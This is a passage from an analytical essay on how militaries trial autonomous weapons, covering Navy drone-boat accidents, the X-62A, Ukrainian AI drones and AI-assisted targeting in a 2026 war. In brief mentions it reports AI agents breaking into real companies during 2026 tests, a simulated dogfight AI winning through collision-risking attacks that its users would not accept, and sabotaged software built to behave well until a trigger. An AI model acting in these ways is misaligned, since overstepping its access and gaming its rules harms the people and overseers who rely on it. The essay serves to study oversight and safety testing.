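If the trial goes well, the squadron should widen one limit at a time. If it doubles the search area, the flight time and the number of drones at once, it won't know which change caused the next failure. CNAS points out that crashing an uncrewed aircraft doesn't endanger a pilot, and recommends adjusting test-safety rules accordingly. That would let the squadron try harder manoeuvres sooner, though people on the ground still need protection.

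### Expecting to lose control

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, thinks militaries should assume that some failures will get past every test. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he argues that complex and opaque new technologies will lead to accidents, sabotage and emergent effects, which arise when systems interact, even if each one works properly alone. He also argues that the American national security establishment will lose control of its creations several times.

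Trials help with some of these three problems more than others. They are good at revealing accidents that happen fairly often. They can also reveal emergent effects among a military's own systems, if it tests them together, but not effects that depend on an enemy's software. They help least against sabotage, because a saboteur can write code that behaves perfectly until a certain date or signal, so a sabotaged drone could pass 30,000 trials and still fail in the first hour of a war.

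Danzig also disputes the idea that military superiority makes a country safe. Superiority may deter attacks but not accidents. New technology also spreads to other countries, which may spend less on safety, and their accidents can do harm beyond their borders. He therefore expects the pursuit of superiority to increase the risk of losing control.

He reasons from experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks, and admits that nobody can reliably estimate the risks. So his argument gives strong reason to expect failures, but little basis for estimating how often they will happen or how bad they will be. The AI agents that broke into real companies during tests in 2026 fit his prediction well.

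Danzig is more doubtful about human operators than much of the evidence justifies. He thinks keeping people in the loop has little and declining benefit. In Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can’t Control AI* (2018), he says designers can't rely on people as much as they would like to think, and need to consider from the start what could go wrong. He is right about a crew facing a dozen fast missiles. But an operator who approves each shot a slow drone takes can usually limit a fault to one wrong attack, and a trial can measure how often operators catch mistakes.

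His practical advice applies either way. He wants the military to plan for inadvertent failures as seriously as for attacks, design systems that fail less harmfully and recover more easily, and work with its opponents to agree on reporting and shared contingency plans. For a drone squadron, this could mean deciding beforehand who grounds the other copies, who warns nearby units and who calls the neighbouring country. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) applies similar thinking to advanced AI in civilian infrastructure and recommends comprehensive emergency protocols.

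The safety engineer Nancy Leveson would rather keep technology whose safety cannot be assured out of the most dangerous systems. In a paper about nuclear weapons for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), she asks whether the Pentagon is willing to give up "sexy new but unassurable technology" and remove unnecessary complexity. For nuclear weapons she is surely right, because one failure could be catastrophic and no trial could be large enough. Her standard is harder to apply to a small drone that attacks radars at sea, because the damage from a mistake is limited and commanders can learn from it.

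### The case against experimenting

The most serious objection is that a trial in a war endangers people who never agreed to take part. Unlike a patient in a drug trial, a farmer who lives under the search area of an experimental drone can't refuse. Allied pilots may also fly past without knowing that anyone is testing a new air-defence program. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his side doesn't worry about fielding technology that fails: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That attitude is reasonable for a cheap drone with a human pilot, because a failure mostly endangers the mission. It is less reasonable if the first sign of trouble is a strike on civilians.

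Defenders of trials can reply that militaries will learn from early use whether or not they call it an experiment. The sociologist Brian Wynne, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, described technology as "a form of large-scale, real time experiment". If the alternative is to send out 1,000 untried drones in the first week of a war, a careful trial with six is much safer. But this argument holds only if the military would have used the drones anyway. It doesn't justify testing a weapon over a town when a silent trial or a test over empty sea would provide the same information.

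A trial can also show an enemy what a weapon does. The enemy may record its signals, collect its wreckage and work out a defence before the weapon is needed. A military could hold back its best software for a major war, but it would then fight that war with the software it had tested least. Exposure does less harm to cheap drones with frequent updates than to an expensive missile that will stay the same for 20 years.

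The Pentagon has used a similar argument to keep test results from the public. Its testing office now requires a government access card to read annual reports that had been public for years. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that an official defended the change by citing the fear that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities. AI does make it easier to combine scattered facts, but a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) notes that the law requires an unclassified version of these reports. A shorter public version could omit the details an enemy needs and still let taxpayers and soldiers see which weapons don't work.

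People may also become committed to a flawed weapon because they have invested in trying it. From 2014 the US Army paired Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an older surveillance drone that took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather the helicopters could. Units began leaving their Shadows at home when they deployed, but the programme lasted until 2025. Steckler served in a squadron that the Army named its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly, he says, for its dogged commitment to the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing that the pairing would end, the Army was still publishing papers that praised it.

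More trials would not have helped, because the soldiers who used the Shadow already knew it didn't work. The Army lacked a way for their reports to reach people who could cancel the Shadow, and officers could not send bad news without harming their careers. Steckler recommends anonymous channels for reporting failing systems. Deciding in advance what would end a trial also helps, if someone outside the programme has the authority to enforce the decision.

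The last difficulty, which has no good solution, is that trials cannot cover the situations that matter most, such as the first hours of a crisis between nuclear powers. These situations are rare, and nobody would create one to test a weapon. A clean record in ordinary patrols could make commanders confident in a weapon during a crisis, when that record no longer applies. Trials can justify using a weapon in conditions like those already tested. In other conditions, commanders have to rely on limits that work even if the software fails.

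### Do militaries slow down to test?

Thorough testing can delay a weapon. The US Navy awarded a contract for the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012. It first flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. It then had a series of accidents that grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give it up. The testing did not prevent these accidents, though there might have been more without it.

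Steckler identifies testing as only one of eight barriers to the US military's adoption of AI, and it is often not the main one. The Replicator programme aimed to field several thousand autonomous systems by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds by then. Two officials involved in the programme mainly blamed its contracting and selection procedures.

A country at war can move much faster. Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve uncrewed systems, and now takes as little as two weeks. This makes sense for cheap drones that units can easily abandon, and when the alternative is losing territory. Steckler says hundreds of American troops died in Iraq and Afghanistan because the military waited years for mine-resistant vehicles. But rushed weapons have also failed. The M16 rifle jammed in Vietnam, and the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production in the Second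 World War and lost more of them to engine trouble than to the enemy.

Congress created the Pentagon's independent testing office in 1983, after the M16's failures and embarrassing tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Congress strengthened the law in 1986 because tests of the Bradley armoured vehicle had been unrealistic, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* by POGO, an American watchdog group. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian posts. He expected to save $300 million a year and said redundant functions were hindering rapid fielding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

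Sources disagree about the size of the cut because they start from different numbers. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, while an official told DefenseScoop that it employed 82 civilians. The reduction to 30 was therefore between 63% and 76%. Figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, add up to 45 posts by January 2026, so the office has recovered some of its staff.

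The number of weapon programmes overseen by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of these removals were harmless. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the reasons included programmes being cancelled, merged or judged to no longer need oversight. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the Pentagon had stopped work on the contract with the outside analysts who managed the data.

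GAO's evidence comes largely from these employees, who have an interest in more staff and money. Its published findings include no example of a weapon that reached troops with a defect because of the cuts, but such defects would be hard to find, since the people who would have documented them have left.

The gap is probably widest for new kinds of weapon. Scanlon reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps in buying weapons. The office's staff worry that the armed services could use this route to avoid legally required tests. A small autonomous drone is a natural candidate for the route because it costs little and its developers want to update it often.

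The Pentagon still tests drones, but increasingly through competitions. According to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*, eight companies competed in Michigan in November 2026 with reusable bomber drones, one of which had been developed in two and a half weeks as a prototype. A competition like this is a good way to choose the better of two drones, but it can't show that either one makes a serious mistake less than once in 10,000 encounters. A company that spends two and a half weeks on a design also has little time to look for rare faults.

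The need for experiments slows large, expensive weapons much more than cheap ones, and competition pressures militaries to skip the experiments for both. Skipping them may not speed up adoption as much as supporters hope. Steckler expects troops who receive unready equipment to either stop using it or take greater risks with it, and he thinks fully autonomous systems are unlikely to spread widely until they have proved trustworthy. A military can order 10,000 drones in a month, but captains who don't trust the software can leave it uninstalled.

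## What trials and early combat use have shown

Crews' trust in autonomous weapons depends partly on how the weapons have performed outside the laboratory. Most of the public evidence comes from boats and drones that steer themselves while a person chooses the target. This evidence is still relevant to command because steering software can also fail in many machines at once or keep running when everyone wants it to stop.

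### The US Navy's drone boats

The US Navy had at least three accidents with autonomous boats off California between May and July 2025. In May, while the Navy was trying to launch 30 of them, boats stopped accepting commands and idled. Sailors towed them in overnight, finishing at nine the next morning, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The boats relied on Lattice, Anduril's control software.

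The Navy was launching 30 boats, but not all of them may have failed. TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* puts the number of failures at more than a dozen, while Anduril says that several boats needed a tow. Whichever count is right, the boats appear to have shared a fault. It did little harm because the boats stopped when something went wrong, though they then became a hazard to other vessels.

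Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software was immediately corrected and checked. They also accused Anduril of misguiding the military. The Navy said the exercise was safe. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that the company called large exercises the right place to find faults, because they bring together systems built on different assumptions, and said engineers fixed this one before testing resumed. That is a reasonable defence of the fault, but it doesn't address the accusation that Anduril misguided the military.

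The most dangerous accident happened on 23 June, while support boats were towing drone boats out of a harbour with their autonomy switched off. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an excerpt from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes the sequence:

1. An operator on the dock accidentally sent one drone a message that removed the lock on its autonomy mode, and the mode came on.
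2. The drone's software, made by the defence contractor L3Harris, required it to stay 80 metres from all other objects. It could hardly do that while tied to a towboat.
3. The drone sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat, which capsized and threw its captain into the water.
4. The drone then turned back and approached at speed, for reasons that remain unclear.
5. Another captain put his boat between the drone and the man in the water, and a third boat pulled him out.

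All this took three minutes, and the towboat's captain could not take control of the drone. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson who blamed an "inadvertent command" and said the team had stopped for a safety review. L3Harris said the operator who made the mistake did not work for the company.

Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. Rival companies also began sharing safety lessons. The changes suggest that the design was at fault as well as the operator, since one mistaken message could activate a drone next to people who could not stop it.

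In July a boat stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second boat hit the stalled boat's side, jumped over its deck and crashed back into the water. Jeans's Reuters report that August, which revealed the collision, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed both this accident and the capsizing on software failures and human error. Part of the problem was poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate software meant to direct them.

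The Pentagon then indefinitely paused an L3Harris contract worth nearly $20 million, and the Navy office that buys drone boats came under review. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. Saronic and BlackSea, which made the two boats, declined to comment.

The July collision shows that stopping is not always a safe response. A stationary boat is fairly safe in an empty sea, but not when other boats are approaching at speed. Designers therefore need to decide what the rest of a group does when one boat fails. The simplest rule is for every boat nearby to slow down until a person has located the stopped boat.

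### Patrols in the Gulf

The Navy had already run a longer trial in the Middle East. Its Fifth Fleet set up Task Force 59 in Bahrain in September 2021 to use uncrewed boats and AI on real patrols. Many of the boats were Saildrone Explorers, unarmed sailing drones about seven metres long that carry cameras and can stay at sea for months. Software helped steer them and pick out unusual activity, and people decided how to respond.

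On 29 August 2022 an Iranian Revolutionary Guard ship began towing one of the Saildrones away. The Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians let the drone go after about four hours. Three days later an Iranian warship took two more from the Red Sea and kept them overnight. American officials said the drones came back without their cameras. Iran claimed the drones had endangered shipping.

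The Navy physically lost its boats in these incidents, though nobody lost control of the software. It helped that the boats were unarmed, because an armed boat with orders to defend itself might have fired at the Iranian ship. Instead, the American crew had four hours to settle the matter without violence.

Task Force 59 later tested weapons in an October 2023 exercise, in which an uncrewed speedboat hit a target boat with small guided munitions. A person ashore decided when to attack. The task force's record therefore provides good evidence about long patrols but very little about boats that choose their own targets.

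### A fighter flown by software

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that software can fly while safety pilots on board can take over. The US Air Force and DARPA flew it under AI control 21 times between December 2022 and September 2023. In September 2023, it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at closing speeds of up to 1,200 miles an hour.

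DARPA announced in 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to take over during the dogfights, but it did not say which aircraft won. The software flew without live weapons against an opponent that people had chosen, so these flights tested manoeuvring rather than target selection.

In a 2020 simulation, an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, partly by making head-on gun attacks that pilots avoid in training because the aircraft might collide. These attacks worked under the simulation's rules, but the program's users would not have accepted them in a real aircraft. For the later X-62A tests, the developers had to make the software follow the same safety rules as human pilots.

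The test team changed more than 100,000 lines of software over the 21 flights. Correcting the software that quickly is impressive, but it makes the safety record harder to interpret. Even if one version had flown all 21 flights without trouble, the 3/*n* rule would allow a failure rate of up to about one flight in seven, and no version flew that many. The safety pilots also sat in the aircraft, so jamming could not have stopped them from taking control, an advantage that operators of an uncrewed fighter would not have.

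### Swarms and drone forces

In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and small aerial drones and no infantry. The attack succeeded, but CSIS reports that people operated the machines remotely, and many drones flying at once are not a swarm if people fly each one separately.

In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that one Ukrainian unit had used drone coordination software from a company called Swarmer more than 100 times in combat, usually with three drones. A person chose the target area and authorised the strike, and the drones coordinated with one another to set when each would drop its bombs. This autonomy was modest, but it reportedly let three people do work that would otherwise have taken nine.

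In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a much larger test in which, it said, one soldier supervised more than 200 drones. If the soldier spent ten seconds approving each drone's attack, 200 approvals would take about 33 minutes. In a real battle, the soldier would probably have to approve attacks in groups or leave the choice to the software. A television report can't show how well either approach would work against an enemy.

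American programmes have been more cautious. According to Isegoria's excerpt, the people behind the Pentagon's Replicator programme were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat, let alone having boats coordinate an attack. Steckler reports that swarms in Ukraine still operate under at least one pilot's control, and that in January 2026 the head of the Ukrainian drone company The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated". A Ukrainian drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition, scoring 99.3 out of 100, over ten points more than the runner-up.

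### The last kilometre in Ukraine

Most reports of AI drones in Ukraine concern target recognition and autonomous navigation, which CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* treats as separate functions. Target recognition helps the operator spot an object and lock on to it. Autonomous navigation, which includes guidance over the last stretch of the flight, then takes the drone to the object even if jamming cuts its link to the operator.

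A person still chooses the target when the two work this way, so the weapon is semi-autonomous, like a HARM missile fired at a chosen radar. CSIS reports that operators can typically lock on from about a kilometre away in combat, compared with 300 metres for earlier systems. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in 36 seconds, so the crew hands over control only briefly. A civilian could walk into view during that time, but the situation has far less time to change than during a Harpy's two-and-a-half-hour search.

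These drones were also a small part of the war when CSIS did its research. In 2024, Ukraine built nearly two million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, about 0.5% of that total. According to Steckler, it trained more than 50,000 drone pilots the next year because people still outperformed the available autonomous systems.

### Where the 70–80% hit rate comes from

The common claim that AI raises a drone's hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80% is better read as an informed estimate than as the result of a controlled trial. Steckler repeats the claim and attributes it to CSIS's March 2025 study, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of which have products to sell.

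The figures also don't quite fit the study's headline claim that autonomous navigation makes success three to four times as likely. An increase from 20% to 70% is 3.5 times, but an increase from 10% to 80% is eight times. The claim is right only if the success rate without autonomous navigation was near 20%, the top of its range.

CSIS adds that forces can often hit a target with one or two of the new drones instead of eight or nine. This is consistent with the percentages, since a 12% success rate means using about eight drones per hit on average and a 75% rate means using 1.3. But it may be the same estimate in another form, so it only weakly confirms them. Anduril's statement that jamming left many drones with hit rates of 10–15% early in the war somewhat supports the lower figure, though the company was explaining why its own drones had struggled.

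The success rate depends on which drones are counted. If an army launches 100 drones and loses 40 to jamming, faults and gunfire before the last kilometre, guidance over that kilometre cannot raise the success rate above 60% of launched drones. A rate of 70–80% would then require software that also helped earlier in the flight, or a count that excluded drones that never got close enough to lock on.

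Success is also loosely defined. CSIS says Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a specific point on the target. A drone that explodes beside a truck might count as a success, even though a skilled pilot aiming for the engine would call it a miss.

The figures don't include how often failed drones endanger civilians, which matters more for command and control than the success rate. If 75% of the drones succeed, the other 25% might crash in empty fields or hit civilian cars, and a commander would need very different limits on where to use the drones in each case.

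### Drones that may choose their own targets

There is less evidence that weapons can select targets independently. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) calls the V2U the closest anyone has come to full autonomy on board a drone. It says that nobody has fielded the complete capability, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

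Part of the confusion may come from the standard CSIS uses, which is a drone that takes a goal, plans its own route, finds a target and decides how to strike it. A drone that flies a preset route and dives at the first truck it recognises falls short of that standard, but it is still an autonomous weapon because nobody chose the truck. Wreckage can show that a V2U has the camera and processor to do this, but it is much harder to tell from the wreckage whether a person picked the target before launch.

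In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone and similar weapons against retreating troops in 2020. It described the weapons as able to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say that the drones had been in autonomous mode or had killed anyone by themselves, though many news reports called this the first attack by a killer robot. The manufacturer said an operator had to order each attack.

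Steckler describes the front in Ukraine as rife with friendly fire and with drones interfering with each other's signals. He attributes this to the difficulty of coordinating hundreds of systems in crowded airspace rather than to software choosing the wrong targets. If an autonomous drone did misidentify a target, the error would be hard to document once the drone had exploded.

On 5 October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down one of Russia's own drones, apparently deliberately, over Ukrainian-held territory. The drone was an S-70 Okhotnik, a large experimental combat model. Analysts think the Russians had lost control of it and wanted to keep it from the Ukrainians, who recovered the wreckage anyway. Russia has not explained what happened. If the analysts are right, the Russians could stop the drone only by destroying it, and they were able to do so because a crewed fighter was flying close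 by.

### What is established about the Iran war

AI helped the US military choose targets much faster in the 2026 war with Iran, but that doesn't mean weapons chose their own targets. The main system was Maven, Palantir's software for finding and processing targets. Steckler reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. An official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery said that image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process each day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000.

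If those figures are right, Maven could process nearly 15 times as many targets as American forces struck, so the supply of processed targets probably no longer limited the bombing. The spare capacity could have given people more time to check each target, but the figures measure speed, not accuracy, and don't show whether anyone used it that way. The military has opened a formal investigation into the strike on the school in Minab, which could help show whether faster targeting contributed to a mistake.

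The war also included the first combat use of LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, less than a year after its manufacturer won a contract. US Central Command has said LUCAS is designed to operate autonomously, but this may only mean that it flies itself to coordinates a person has entered. It is not publicly known whether LUCAS selected targets itself in Iran.

### Where the failures came from

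Ordinary tests can miss a problem that decides whether a weapon works, as accounts of Anduril's small Ghost helicopter drone show. Anduril sent about 40 to Ukraine early in the war, and they struggled against Russian jamming. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites a person with direct knowledge as saying the company had misunderstood how terrain and jamming could disrupt flight plans. Anduril replied that everyone was having problems with jamming. It kept engineers with Ukrainian units, redesigned the drone and delivered the new version, the Ghost X, in December 2023.

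The table compares this case with the Navy's accidents. The entries are judgements based on incomplete accounts.

| Failure | Did earlier tests miss it? | Was the weakness already known? | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone boats idling, May 2025 | Apparently | No sign that it was | Integrating Anduril's software with the boats |
| Towboat capsizing, June 2025 | Apparently | No sign that it was | Operator error and a lock that was too easy to remove |
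| Drone boats colliding, July 2025 | Partly | Perhaps, since poor communication between systems also played a part in June | Integration and human error |
| Ghost drones in Ukraine | Yes | Russian jamming was known, but the company underestimated it | Tests and design that did not match the battlefield |

The Patriot's friend-or-foe system, which had performed poorly in exercises before the 2003 shootdowns, is a clearer case of neglect than any of these. The July collision comes closest, because the Navy had stopped for a safety review only weeks earlier. But without a published investigation, it is impossible to tell whether the same fault caused both accidents.

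Most of the failures occurred when one company's software had to work with another company's boat, or when a person gave a command without realising what it would do. Testing each part separately would probably not have revealed these problems, which is a good argument for trials with complete systems and ordinary crews. None of the failures involved software mistaking a civilian object for a military target, but the Navy was not letting the boats choose what to attack, so these cases don't show how likely that error is.

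### Successes in public, failures in private

In April 2025 the Navy's drone-boat office publicised on LinkedIn a successful demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's boats. The Navy's engineering centre NIWC Atlantic published photographs of its staff tracking a different drone boat across the Atlantic that summer. The public learned about the July collision only because people gave Reuters videos of it. The Navy declined to comment.

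Manufacturers have the same incentive. Defense Daily reported that Anduril announced its role in a Navy exercise in 2024, a year before the boats running its software went idle. Naval News' *Ultra Maritime, Anduril Track UUV Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* describes a July 2026 trial in which a sonar "consistently" detected and classified underwater drones. A commander would need to know how often the sonar missed a drone or raised a false alarm.

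Selective reporting can make a poor weapon look as good as a reliable one. Suppose one drone fails 10 of 500 tests and another fails 100. If each manufacturer announces five successes and reporters discover three failures of each drone, both drones have the same public record, even though the second fails ten times as often.

Anduril's Altius drone is hard to judge because public accounts of it conflict. Soldiers from Ukraine's security service found that it crashed and missed targets, and Ukrainian forces stopped using it in 2024, according to TechCrunch's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. Two more crashed in US Air Force tests in November 2025, one after falling 8,000 feet. But Britain's defence ministry said the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with the Altius drones it had recently received. Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed, and Ukraine's armed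 forces would not discuss the drone's performance because such information is secret.

Public reports can also be biased toward failures, because journalists look for dramatic ones and a rival company or an unhappy official may have reasons to leak them. Anduril says the reported incidents are a tiny part of the thousands of tests it runs each year, and that failing often is how it improves. Both claims are plausible, but they would be more persuasive if Anduril gave a count of its failures.

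Anduril's evidence of success has similar gaps. The company says that an Army brigade flew the Ghost X on nearly 400 sorties and performed "300 percent more effectively" against a mock enemy than units without it. But the Army had also given that brigade many other kinds of new equipment, so the drone may explain only part of the difference.

AI companies were more open about their agents' break-ins in 2026. Anthropic, for example, published how many test runs it had reviewed and how many went wrong. Militaries could publish similar counts for many trials without revealing how a weapon works. The Senate committee's proposed database would need to cover uneventful runs as well as failures and near misses.
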